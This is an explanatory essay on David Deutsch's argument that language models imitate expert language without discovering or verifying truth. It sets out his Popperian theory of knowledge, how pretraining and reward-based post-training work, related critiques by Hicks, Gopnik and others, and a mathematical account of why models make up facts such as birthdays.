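# David Deutsch's argument that language models imitate expert language rather than discover or verify truth

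## Deutsch's theory of knowledge and how a language model produces an answer

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs trained on vast amounts of text, first to predict what comes next in a document and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Their answers often have the vocabulary, tone and structure of specialists' writing, and people disagree about why. Some think the models have learned much of what specialists know, while others think they have learned only how specialists write and can neither discover truths nor tell them from widespread mistakes. Much of the philosophical support for the second view comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who considers language models very useful but denies that they understand anything or create knowledge.

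Deutsch works at the University of Oxford. The editorial introduction to his *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) credits him with founding quantum computation, the study of computers that exploit the laws of quantum physics, in a 1985 paper. In two books for general readers, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he discusses physics and computation alongside a theory of how knowledge grows. The contents page in *Excerpt of The Fabric of Reality* summarizes the theory as "Conjecture, criticism and refutation, but not induction."

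### Problems, guesses and criticism

The core of Deutsch's theory comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994), who held that inquiry starts with a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that scientists first meet a difficulty and then choose observations to test a proposed solution. Deutsch (2011) defines a problem as a conflict between ideas in *The Reach of Explanations*, the first chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*. For example, people expected unsupported things to fall and lights to run out of fuel, but the stars stayed up and shone steadily. To solve a problem, someone has to guess at an answer, which Popper called a conjecture. Criticism is the search for errors in that conjecture, by argument or by experiment. When a conjecture fails, people try another, and one that succeeds usually brings new problems.

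Deutsch rejects induction, the supposed method of reaching general truths by extending a pattern in past experience. In the standard example, we infer that the sun will rise tomorrow because we have seen it rise every morning. Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that no set of past observations logically implies anything about the next one. Deutsch thinks this objection is too weak. Most scientific theories are about things nobody has experienced, such as the inside of a star, so extending experience would not produce them. The future also often differs from the past in ways that people correctly foresee. Before 2000, Deutsch had seen thousands of calendars with years beginning "19", yet on 31 December 1999 he expected the next one to begin "20" because he understood how calendars work. Even judging that an event has repeated requires a theory. For example, a sunrise seen in a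 mirror does not count as a second sunrise, and from orbit the sun may rise every ninety minutes.

On this view, experience helps people choose between guesses they have already made. Popper stressed that one genuine exception refutes a universal law, but no number of agreeing cases proves it. He allowed that a theory earns "corroboration" by surviving severe tests. Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, goes further and holds that results which agree with a theory give it no support. He also holds that a failed prediction creates a problem for a theory, but the theory is refuted only when a good rival explains the same facts. For example, when neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, and so to contradict general relativity, the only good explanation anyone found was a badly attached optical cable.

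Few philosophers share Deutsch's complete rejection of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Popper unusual among contemporary philosophers for denying that science ever uses it, and *Physics Today*'s reviewer of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* thought its treatment of twentieth-century philosophy "close to caricature". The main rival is the Bayesian view, on which a rational person believes each theory to some degree and adjusts that degree as evidence comes in. Deutsch objects that such updating can tune or rank existing ideas but cannot produce a new one. A Bayesian can accept this and still hold that evidence makes some theories more probable than others, which Deutsch denies. This disagreement matters for language models because training adjusts a program to fit an enormous body of examples. Someone who thinks knowledge can come from examples has one less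 reason to doubt that a model acquires it.

Deutsch applies the same reasoning to learning from other people, which on his account is never copying. In an interview, Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, he says that the listener does the difficult part by guessing what the speaker means, using the speaker's words and behaviour as clues. He says that each of us therefore ends up with a slightly different version of our native language. This account contrasts with what Popper called the "bucket theory of the mind", the idea that knowledge pours into a learner from outside.

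Deutsch uses "imitation" in two senses, and the difference matters for any claim that a program "merely imitates". In the first sense, an ape can copy simple movements without understanding their purpose. In the second, a child who learns to make a fire by watching an adult cut a groove in wood and pack it with kindling has to guess the purpose of each step. Deutsch holds that people can copy new and complex behaviour only in this second way. It requires conjecture and criticism, so a program capable of it would be well on the way to thinking. In 2019 Deutsch thought that no existing AI could do it.

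The last idea Deutsch takes from Popper is fallibilism, which he defines as the recognition that knowledge has no authoritative sources and that nothing can establish an idea as true or even probable. Deutsch is still a realist: he thinks the world exists whatever anyone believes, and that statements about it are true or false. A fallibilist expects even the best current theories to contain misconceptions, including some that nobody yet questions, and looks for them. For example, quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so at least one of them is false, although physicists rightly rely on both.

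### Good explanations are hard to vary

Deutsch adds that the purpose of the guesses is to explain. He told the investor Naval Ravikant, in the second part of Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), that Popper had not concentrated enough on explanation, which he regards as the purpose of science and not just a useful by-product. An explanation in this sense states what exists, how it behaves and why, and accounts for something that puzzles us. A prediction alone does not do this. Someone who has watched enough conjuring can predict, by rule of thumb, that the ball will be missing when the conjurer lifts the cup. But without knowing how the trick is done, they cannot tell whether it would work with lighted candles in place of balls.

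Many explanations are worthless, however, and testing does not weed them out. In the book and in a 2009 talk, *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch gives the example of the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring, and releases her under a marriage contract that makes her return each year. While she is away, her mother Demeter grieves and makes the world cold. The myth is testable because, if Demeter's grief causes winter, winter must come everywhere at once. A Greek who had heard about Australia could have shown that it does not.

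The myth is a poor explanation because every detail of it could be different. Persephone could have escaped, for example, and come back each spring to take revenge by filling the underworld with cold air, which drives warm air up to the surface. This version fits the same observations but gives a nearly opposite account of what is happening. Learning that Australia's seasons are reversed would not have refuted the original myth either, because the storyteller could reply that Demeter banishes the warmth only from her own neighbourhood and that it has to go somewhere. An account that can be adjusted to fit any observation in this way does not explain any of them.

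The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis leans at a constant angle as the planet goes round the sun, so each hemisphere tips towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. Sunlight heats a surface less when it strikes at a slant. Each part of this explanation is needed. We can check the effect of slanting light without reference to seasons, and the same tilt explains the changing height of the midday sun. If the seasons had turned out to match in both hemispheres, the theory's defenders could not have saved it, since no small adjustment makes a tilted axis produce that result. Deutsch calls such an explanation "hard to vary" because changing its details spoils it.

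A hard-to-vary explanation also applies beyond the facts that prompted it, a property Deutsch calls reach. An ancient astronomer who had never left the Mediterranean could have worked out from the tilt of the Earth's axis that lands far to the south have summer during the Greek winter. If he had restricted the theory to the known world to avoid this conclusion, he would have given up the claim that the tilt causes the seasons, even at home, and kept only a rule of thumb about when they come.

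The idea is limited as a standard for judging answers, as Deutsch partly acknowledges. He lists the marks of a bad explanation (it fails to account for the facts, it conflicts with other good explanations, or it could be stretched to fit anything) but gives no way to measure them. Someone has to judge how easily the details could be changed, which usually takes some knowledge of the subject. Whether an explanation counts as good also depends on what else people know at the time, so a good explanation can be false and even contain less truth than a bad one.

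### Universal explainers, and why AI is not AGI

If explanations do not come from observations, something else must create them. Deutsch recognises two processes that create knowledge: biological evolution and human thought. He explains the difference in the first part of Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), with the examples of a beetle and a campfire. The bombardier beetle squirts boiling liquid at its enemies. Natural selection could build up this ability gradually, because cold liquid is some use and warmer liquid is more. Only humans and their close relatives have made campfires, because half a campfire is useless. A person can learn to make one by imagining the result and working through ideas that fail.

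Deutsch calls human beings universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reasoning from the book. If we cannot understand some part of reality because we lack memory or speed, tools from pencil and paper to computers can remove the obstacle. If the obstacle is of some deeper kind, then part of the world has no explanation we could ever reach, a claim Deutsch puts on a par with belief in the supernatural. One reader of the post objected that a person could carry out every step of a calculation and still not understand the result. Another objected that people cannot notice a thought they are unable to have. Deutsch partly concedes the second point to Naval, saying that nobody can know there is no limit ahead, but that it is arbitrary to assume one without explaining it. This is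 a good reason not to plan around a limit, but it does not show that none exists.

Deutsch believes that machines could think. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues this from a principle he calls the universality of computation: a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical process in as much detail as one likes. Brains are physical, so some program must be able to do what a brain does. Researchers call such a program artificial general intelligence, or AGI. For Deutsch, its defining ability is creating new explanations, and a program with this ability would be a person, with a person's rights. Machines still lack such a program. He told Sana that a brain, a chess engine and a language model are equal in computing power, and that nobody yet understands, even in principle, what kind of program would think.

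In Deutsch's view, ordinary AI is not a step towards AGI. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of a talk Deutsch gave to a Cambridge audience, reports him as saying that AI, as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI. A chess engine, for example, cannot search every possible continuation of a position because there are far too many, and according to Deutsch every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the search more tightly to the lines likely to win. The engine's goal stays fixed, whereas an AGI could learn chess but could also play for the most interesting position, invent a different game or refuse to play. Deutsch concludes that anyone who wants to build an AGI will have to abandon the usual method of building AI, in which programmers define a testable objective and train the program to meet it.

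Deutsch therefore puts little trust in tests of behaviour. When Sana's interviewers asked him what would count as a sign of AGI, he said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, and that the machine itself would not supply it. He does give behaviour some weight. He told Naval that he would begin to take a chess program seriously if it announced that it preferred tennis, with nothing in its specification to prompt it. But he argues that without an explanation of how a program produces its output, an observer cannot tell thought from a good copy of it. Critics who judge an AI by its results will find this standard too demanding.

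### Predicting the next token

That reply means that how the program works matters, and a language model's workings begin with a testable objective. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model itself is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

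In pretraining, the first stage, engineers set the parameters by having the network predict existing documents. For a document of *T* tokens, x₁ to x_T, they compute a penalty known as the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summing over t = 1, …, T

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next, given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss for a token is 0.11 if the network gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1. An algorithm then computes which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, changes them all slightly, and moves on to more text. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

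The seasons will serve for an example. Suppose that a hundred documents contain the words "Summer is hotter because the Earth is", that 70 of them continue with "tilted", and that the other 30 repeat a common misconception and continue with "closer" to the sun. If the network has nothing but those words to go on, it achieves the lowest average loss by giving "tilted" a probability of 0.7 and "closer" 0.3:

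−(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3) ≈ 0.61

A network that put 0.99 on the correct word and 0.01 on the mistaken one would do worse, with an average loss of about 1.39, because the loss measures how well the network's probabilities fit the documents, including their errors. Real documents provide more context than seven words, though. Earlier sentences may show that the text comes from an astronomy course or from a list of popular mistakes, and the network has to give different probabilities in each setting to keep its loss low.

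### From predictor to assistant

A network fresh from pretraining continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce four more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start with examples of good answers and train on them with the same loss as before. Then they bring in human preferences. People look at two answers to one question and say which is better, and engineers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer *A* a score r(A). They fit the scores so that

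P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

On this scale, a lead of one point means that about 73% of comparisons should favour *A*. Next, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Developers commonly add a penalty to keep the model from changing too much. Some train on the comparisons directly, without a reward model, and some have another AI do part of the judging from written principles. In each version, the score reflects a judge's opinion of an answer, so it is only as reliable a measure of truth as that opinion.

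Software can grade a model's answers on some tasks. A mathematics problem may have a known answer, code can be run against tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. If a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, scoring each success as 1 and each failure as 0 gives an average of 0.25. A common training method subtracts this average from each score, which gives +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The algorithm then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. A correct solution scores 1 even if no one has written it before, so this training differs in kind from training to predict human text. As with a chess engine, engineers still choose the problems and decide in advance what counts as success.

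Training of this sort also led developers to let models write out their reasoning. Before answering, a current model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, in which it tries one method, tests it on a simple case and starts again if the test fails. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so longer reasoning allows more computation before the model answers. Much of the computation happens inside the network and never appears as text, so the written reasoning is only a partial record of how the model reached its answer.

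Finally, an assistant includes software that can run a web search, open a file or execute a program when the model writes a request in an agreed format. The software adds the result to the text from which the model continues. If a user asks how long the sun stays up in Sydney at the December solstice, a model without this software has to produce a figure from its parameters alone. An assistant of 2026 can set out the geometry, with Sydney at 33.9 degrees south and the earth's axis tilted by 23.4 degrees, and run a short program that gives about 14 hours and 15 minutes. It can then look up a published table, find a figure roughly ten minutes longer, and trace the difference to the bending of sunlight in the air and the width of the sun's disc. The model still generates its answer one token at a time, but it takes the number from the calculation and the table.

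## What Deutsch has said about language models, and the argument in five steps

Deutsch based his opinion of language models on much simpler assistants than that one. He has explained it in interviews, the earliest in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Interviews from 2023 to 2025

Ferriss's *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant* (2023), a podcast conversation from March, lists the inevitability of AGI among its main topics. Tanett's *AGI (with David Deutsch)* (2023), from 8 April, covers the limits of language models and the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Deutsch denies that it is a test. He told Sana that he thinks Alan Turing meant it as an argument aimed at people who thought a thinking machine was impossible. In Deutsch's view, Turing would have accepted that a program can pass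 without thinking and that a thinking program can fail.

Deutsch's fullest statement on language models is in Naval's *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview by Naval and the podcaster Brett Hall. It dates from late 2023 or the first weeks of 2024, as Deutsch mentions having had ChatGPT "since March" and the listing for Naval's *The Deutsch Files IV* (2024) dates the second part of the series to 26 January 2024. He had tried only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. He calls the chatbot incredibly useful and says he uses it many times a day, often for questions he could have searched on Google but that weren't worth the time. He had expected a chatbot this good to take decades. But he says it is often wrong, and sounds very confident when it is, so "you can't rely on it, even slightly".

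When Naval asked whether the models understand anything, Deutsch answered "No, none" and added that they do not understand even what they have just said. As part of his evidence, he described asking for a photorealistic picture of Socrates among his friends, including the young Plato. The program put Socrates on a sort of throne, so Deutsch asked it to bring Socrates down to the others' level and make Plato taller, noting that Plato was a wrestler. In the new picture, Plato was bare-chested and muscular, but Socrates was still the tallest. Three or four more requests failed to produce a picture with Plato clothed. Deutsch said that even the worst human artist would understand a correction like that. The example is weak evidence about language models, because ChatGPT passed such requests to a separate image generator, DALL-E, which may have caused the failure.

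Naval put to Deutsch an argument common among AI researchers, that a model starts by memorising sums and at some point forms a general method of addition inside its network. Deutsch replied that language models do mathematics much like students who don't understand it. Students who take enough practice tests get a feel for the tests, but they don't learn mathematics that way. He thought a model might progress in the same way from one-digit to two-digit numbers without learning the procedure, and that being able to handle three digits would not enable it to handle four. In his view, a model also didn't know what multiplication is. If asked, it would give "a sort of encyclopedia definition", but if then told to do what it had just described, it would not do it. He said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem about prime numbers, would show him wrong.

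The comparison implies that a language model, like a student with only a feel for the tests, should do well on familiar kinds of question and badly on those just beyond them. Multiplication is one way to check this. A pupil can memorise all hundred products of two single digits, but there are about eight million billion pairs of eight-digit numbers. Nobody will practise more than a tiny fraction of them, so anyone who multiplies them reliably must be following a method. The models of 2023 often got long multiplications wrong. An assistant of 2026 can get the product right by writing a short program, so the failure Deutsch pointed to has gone. He could answer that a student with a calculator has not learned multiplication either, but that answer depends on his theory of understanding and no longer on any mistake the assistant makes.

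Deutsch came closest to the idea of expert register when discussing Darwin. Naval wondered whether combining words in enough ways might amount to creativity. Deutsch replied that *On the Origin of Species* is somewhere among all possible hundred-page books, but that Darwin did not find it by searching through them. He then imagined giving ChatGPT the book's first sentence and asking it to continue for a page in the style of a 19th-century scientist. He guessed that the page would make sense and be in good English, but add nothing to the first sentence. This was a prediction, which he said he would test. Naval offered some support, saying that on subjects he knows well, ChatGPT "adds a lot of verbiage" and no information. Both were describing empty text rather than misconceptions, which are definite but false claims.

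The Sana interview is undated but seems to be later, because in it Deutsch compares his working speed with his speed before language models. He thinks he writes "maybe twice as fast" with them. He complains that when he says a language model is nothing like an AGI, people assume he is "down on LLMs". He thinks the models are going in a great direction, but one "almost the opposite" of that of AGI. If people use them sanely, he expects them to speed up progress greatly, as printing, computers and the internet did. Those inventions helped by spreading information, which he distinguishes from producing new ideas. Deutsch means the comparison as praise, though it could also serve as a warning about misconceptions, since a printing press copies a mistaken book as easily as a sound one.

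On 24 September 2025, Deutsch took part in a fireside chat with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked him to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile quantum theory with general relativity. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence if the model could also explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. His reason was that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". This standard is looser than the published theory of intelligence he asked for when he spoke to Sana, but it still requires more than a correct result. A model that solved quantum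 gravity because its engineers had set it the problem would apparently not qualify.

### The argument

In these interviews Deutsch denies that models understand what they write, and he warns people not to rely on them. The claim that models entrench misconceptions by sounding like experts goes further. It takes five steps:

1. Developers train language models to reproduce patterns of text, including expert register, which is the vocabulary, tone and structure typical of specialists' writing.
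2. Reproducing these patterns involves neither conjecturing explanations nor criticising them, so models neither discover truths nor verify them.
3. Where most of what people have written on a subject is mistaken, a model's answers will be mistaken too.
4. Readers take expert register as a sign that an answer is true.
5. Models therefore entrench misconceptions, making them more common, more firmly held or harder to correct, and their fluency does not make them an authority.

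The first two steps are close to Deutsch's own words. His encyclopedia definition and his imaginary page of Victorian science illustrate step 1. Step 2 follows his remark to Naval that he saw "no creativity" in the models. A creative thinker makes a bold guess and, when it fails, uses the failure to make a better one. Deutsch said existing systems had nothing like this.

Steps 3 to 5 are a reconstruction, so quoting them as Deutsch's would be a mistake. He may have said something similar in one of his many interviews or on Twitter (now X), but second-hand reports of his opinions need care. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), Hall recalls Popper's remark that it is impossible to speak so that nobody misunderstands, and brings up a claim he had read that day on Twitter about what Deutsch had said.

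One of Deutsch's remarks to Naval counts against step 3. He said that the models' mistakes are "not the same mistakes that a human would make at all", but a model that repeats a widespread misconception makes the same mistake a human would. The two claims can be reconciled, because a model can invent some errors and repeat others. However, Deutsch is complaining about hallucinations and confident blunders, and evidence of those is not evidence that models pass on common errors.

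Other writers have stated the later steps outright. *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, a post on the political philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, gives the example of Google's AI summary reporting that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. The claim came from the satirical website *The Onion*. Hardly anyone will believe it, but the post points out that a model may also repeat false claims that most people, or even most experts, accept. It may then hold back the development of ideas even though it reports its sources accurately.

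Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, raise a related worry from the sociology of science. They draw on a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained how they had decided to ignore a fringe paper. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge, built up mostly by talking to one another within a closed group. A language model depends on the written literature, where a paper that every specialist ignores may look much like one they all accept. Its answers are therefore least secure where knowledge is new. Here the specialists know better but have not written it down, so a model could go wrong even on a subject where expert opinion is sound.

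For step 4, an article in Scientific American imagines a doctor who has never encountered a body and has learned how a diagnosis typically "sounds" only by reading millions of patient reports. The doctor's explanations would be persuasive until the patient found this out. Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "Epistemia" when plausible language replaces evaluation, producing "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Neither argument relies on Popper or Deutsch. The doctor example shows that people care where a diagnosis comes from, but not that the diagnoses would be wrong. A sensible patient would also want to know how often the doctor's diagnoses had been right.

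### Which steps need Deutsch's theory of knowledge

Step 1 describes pretraining fairly, whether or not one agrees with Popper. It describes current models less completely because it leaves out their later training on tasks that software can grade.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1 alone, because a process can produce abilities well beyond those it selects for. Deutsch's own account of human origins depends on this. He told Sana that creativity evolved because it let early humans take in one another's cultural knowledge, by guessing what other people were doing and why. They could also have used it to think of a better campfire, but for hundreds of thousands of years they rarely did. On this account, a need to reproduce other people's behaviour gave rise to the ability to create explanations, and a defender of language models can ask why training to reproduce text could not do the same.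 Deutsch would presumably reply, as he told Naval when asked whether models learn as babies do, that human beings "pick up the meaning". He may be right that models do not, but this is a claim about what happens inside a model, and knowing what its developers trained it to do does not show whether the claim is true.

Deutsch fills the gap with his theory that knowledge grows only by conjecture and criticism, and his judgement that models do neither. Someone who thinks examples can support a general conclusion lacks this reason to accept step 2 in advance, and would have to look at what models can do. Deutsch makes that hard to test. He told Naval that creativity, knowledge and explanation cannot be defined, because a definition would set up a formal system, and a program that met the definition could never get outside that system.

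A weaker form of step 2 doesn't depend on Deutsch. *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses the economist Gary Smith's argument that language models cannot assess whether the text they train on is true. This fits pretraining, where the loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Smith allows that people can correct a model's output in post-training.

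Step 3 needs only the weaker claim that if a model has no independent check on its sources, their errors will tend to reach its answers. If the documents about the seasons had split the other way, with 70 for "closer" and 30 for "tilted", a network with no other information would have learned to favour the wrong word. A philosopher who accepts induction should expect this as much as Deutsch does, since bad examples can mislead anyone who learns from them.

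This is only a tendency, because the context of a question may lead the model to give the astronomers' answer even if most other documents have it wrong. The emphasis on expert register in step 1 therefore works against step 3. A model that imitates astronomers well will tend to say what they say, and astronomers don't think summer comes from being closer to the sun. To repeat a popular misconception in expert register, a model has to combine the specialists' style with the public's beliefs. The argument is simpler where the specialists themselves are mistaken, because a model that imitates them more faithfully will repeat their mistakes more reliably.

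Step 4 is a claim about readers. Its truth does not depend on whether models understand what they write, and only observing readers can settle it.

Step 5 contains two conclusions, which need different support. Steps 3 and 4 are not quite enough to establish entrenchment, which also requires that a model leave people worse informed than their alternative sources would have. If a student gets the wrong explanation of the seasons from a model, but would have found the same explanation on the first page of her search results, the model has not made the misconception more common. It may still have made her more confident in it, if the model's version was more convincing.

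The conclusion that fluency confers no authority requires much less support. If a model can write like an expert whether or not it is right, the expert style by itself is a poor guide to which answers are right. Deutsch does not need even this premise, because as a fallibilist he denies that any source has authority, including human experts. But that reasoning applies equally to textbooks, so a critic who wants to say that models deserve less trust than experts needs some further reason.

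### Using a model without trusting it

Deutsch consults ChatGPT many times a day and also says that nobody can rely on it. A simple calculation shows how both can be reasonable. Suppose that doing a task unaided takes a time *T*, that asking a model and checking its answer takes *c*, and that the answer is right with probability *p*. If the check catches every wrong answer, and the user then does the task unaided, the average time is

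c + (1 − p)T

which is less than *T* whenever c < pT. Take a task of 30 minutes and a check of three. A model that is right only half the time brings the average down to 18 minutes, and it saves time as long as it is right more than once in ten attempts. At no point does the user have to believe an answer without checking it.

A model saves time only when checking its output is much quicker than doing the work, as it is for some of Deutsch's uses. He can see at a glance whether an image shows Plato clothed. When a model helps with his writing, he is the best judge of whether a sentence says what he meant. In Popper's terms, the model produces a candidate and the user criticizes it. Deutsch also points out that much of what people do is not creative, and he welcomes tools that take over some of it. A program that creates no knowledge may be adequate for work that only applies existing knowledge.

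Smith takes a harder line, arguing that people who know the answer don't need to ask a language model and people who don't know it can't trust one. According to the post on Gelman's blog, this is literally true but doesn't make the models useless, because experts who use chatbots effectively are somewhere between knowing and not knowing. A programmer may have forgotten a command, for example, but will recognise it on seeing it and can run it to make sure. Beginners who ask the same question need the answer more but have less to check it against, so the model is less safe for them.

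Checking also catches invented facts more reliably than widespread misconceptions. If a model invents a book, a search will usually expose the error because no library has a copy. But if it repeats a common misconception, a search may turn up dozens of pages that repeat it too, and a user who already shares the belief will see no reason to search. Deutsch's habit of checking therefore protects him well against the hallucinations he complains of, but much less well against the inherited errors in step 3.

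## Whether learning to predict text can teach a model what is true

Learning to predict text can favour a network that represents what is true, if doing so helps it predict words. This can happen even though the pretraining loss doesn't measure truth and rewards a close fit to the documents, including their errors. That feature of the loss seems to support the view that learning to predict text has nothing to do with truth, which would also make both invented and inherited errors unsurprising.

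### The charge of indifference

The best-known argument that language models are indifferent to truth uses terms from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true and hides his purpose in making them. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." For example, if a student writes an essay on a book she hasn't read, some of her sentences may be true, but she would have written them even if they were false.

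In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the concept of bullshit to ChatGPT. They call speech soft bullshit when the speaker doesn't care whether it is true, and hard bullshit when the speaker also means to mislead the audience about what they are doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth, and any it does have come from its design, which is to write like a person. More tentatively, they suggest that passing for an ordinary conversational partner could count as an aim to mislead, which would make the output hard bullshit. They also object to the word "hallucination", because the program produces false statements in the same way as true ones.

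The three philosophers concede that if people are right more often than chance, true sentences will be more likely than false ones, so a program that produces likely text may be fairly accurate. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but its readings can still be reliable. Similarly, a model's statements may depend on what is true even if the model doesn't care about truth. To rule that out, we would need to know what training did to the network, and the argument about intentions doesn't settle that.

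Other critics object to the label itself. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents, and that a language model isn't one. The soft version of the concept was meant to avoid this problem by requiring only a lack of concern for truth, but a rock lacks that concern too. Hicks and his colleagues answer that rocks don't write text that looks like assertion. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) finds several earlier replies incomplete and argues that the thesis has implausible implications and is incoherent in its wider aims. Routledge also argues that talk of bullshit harms education by making it harder to teach students to use the tools safely. The label may still be useful as a warning to readers, but it doesn't indicate how often the text is wrong.

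### Passing on knowledge and finding things out

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik reaches a similar conclusion without asking what a model cares about. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) compare language models to writing, print and libraries, which they call cultural technologies and which pass on what people have already found out. Finding something out takes perception, experiment and theories about causes, which people revise when the world turns out differently than they expected. The three psychologists see no equivalent of this process in language model training.

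Children will copy every step of an adult's routine, including steps that plainly achieve nothing, but they also leave out an adult's obvious mistakes and try things for themselves. This resembles Deutsch's account of the child learning to make a fire. However, Gopnik thinks children can infer causes from statistical patterns, and Deutsch denies that anyone learns that way.

To test the contrast, Yiu and colleagues gave 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models a set of problems in which the usual tool was missing. One was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. A ruler is usually used with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. In a separate task, they asked which object goes best with the compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The table gives the average percentage of expected answers.

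| | Usual companion | Working substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

All the models did worse at finding a substitute than at naming a companion, as the psychologists had predicted. However, GPT-4 came within ten points of the children, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier, almost always failed. Models were therefore improving fast at whatever the test measures. Yiu and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4's score was due to training on images or to human feedback.

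Their other experiments used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Some versions need only one blicket and others need a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, which failed to infer the rule. The children had an advantage because they chose which blocks to try next, while the models had to work from the children's choices. Repeating the test on newer models is difficult because some of the models in the study already cited the group's published articles on blickets in their answers.

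Gopnik has kept to this position. Three-Toed Sloth's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) introduces a *Science* article in which she, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models let people draw on information other people have accumulated. In July 2026 she was still explaining what AI can't do, in The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026).

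### Why a model makes up a birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain some of the errors mathematically. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their analysis assumes that every document in the training data is true. It then compares writing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. Imagine a pool of statements, half of them drawn from the training documents and half chosen at random from the plausible errors. Let V be the set of true statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. Any language model can sort the pool: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Kalai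 and colleagues prove that

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof treats the sorter's two kinds of mistake separately. If the sorter accepts an error, the model gave that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes write it. If the sorter rejects many true statements, a large share of the real text lies below the threshold. To within δ, the same share of the model's output lies below it too. True statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because true statements and errors each make up half the pool.

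A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is small. Pretraining also keeps δ small, because if the model systematically put too much probability on one side of the threshold, shifting some to the other side would lower the loss. The model must therefore make errors in writing wherever it cannot tell true from false, as with a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other people's birthdays.

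How often this happens depends on how many birthdays are missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the number of birthdays that appear exactly once, using a method due to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

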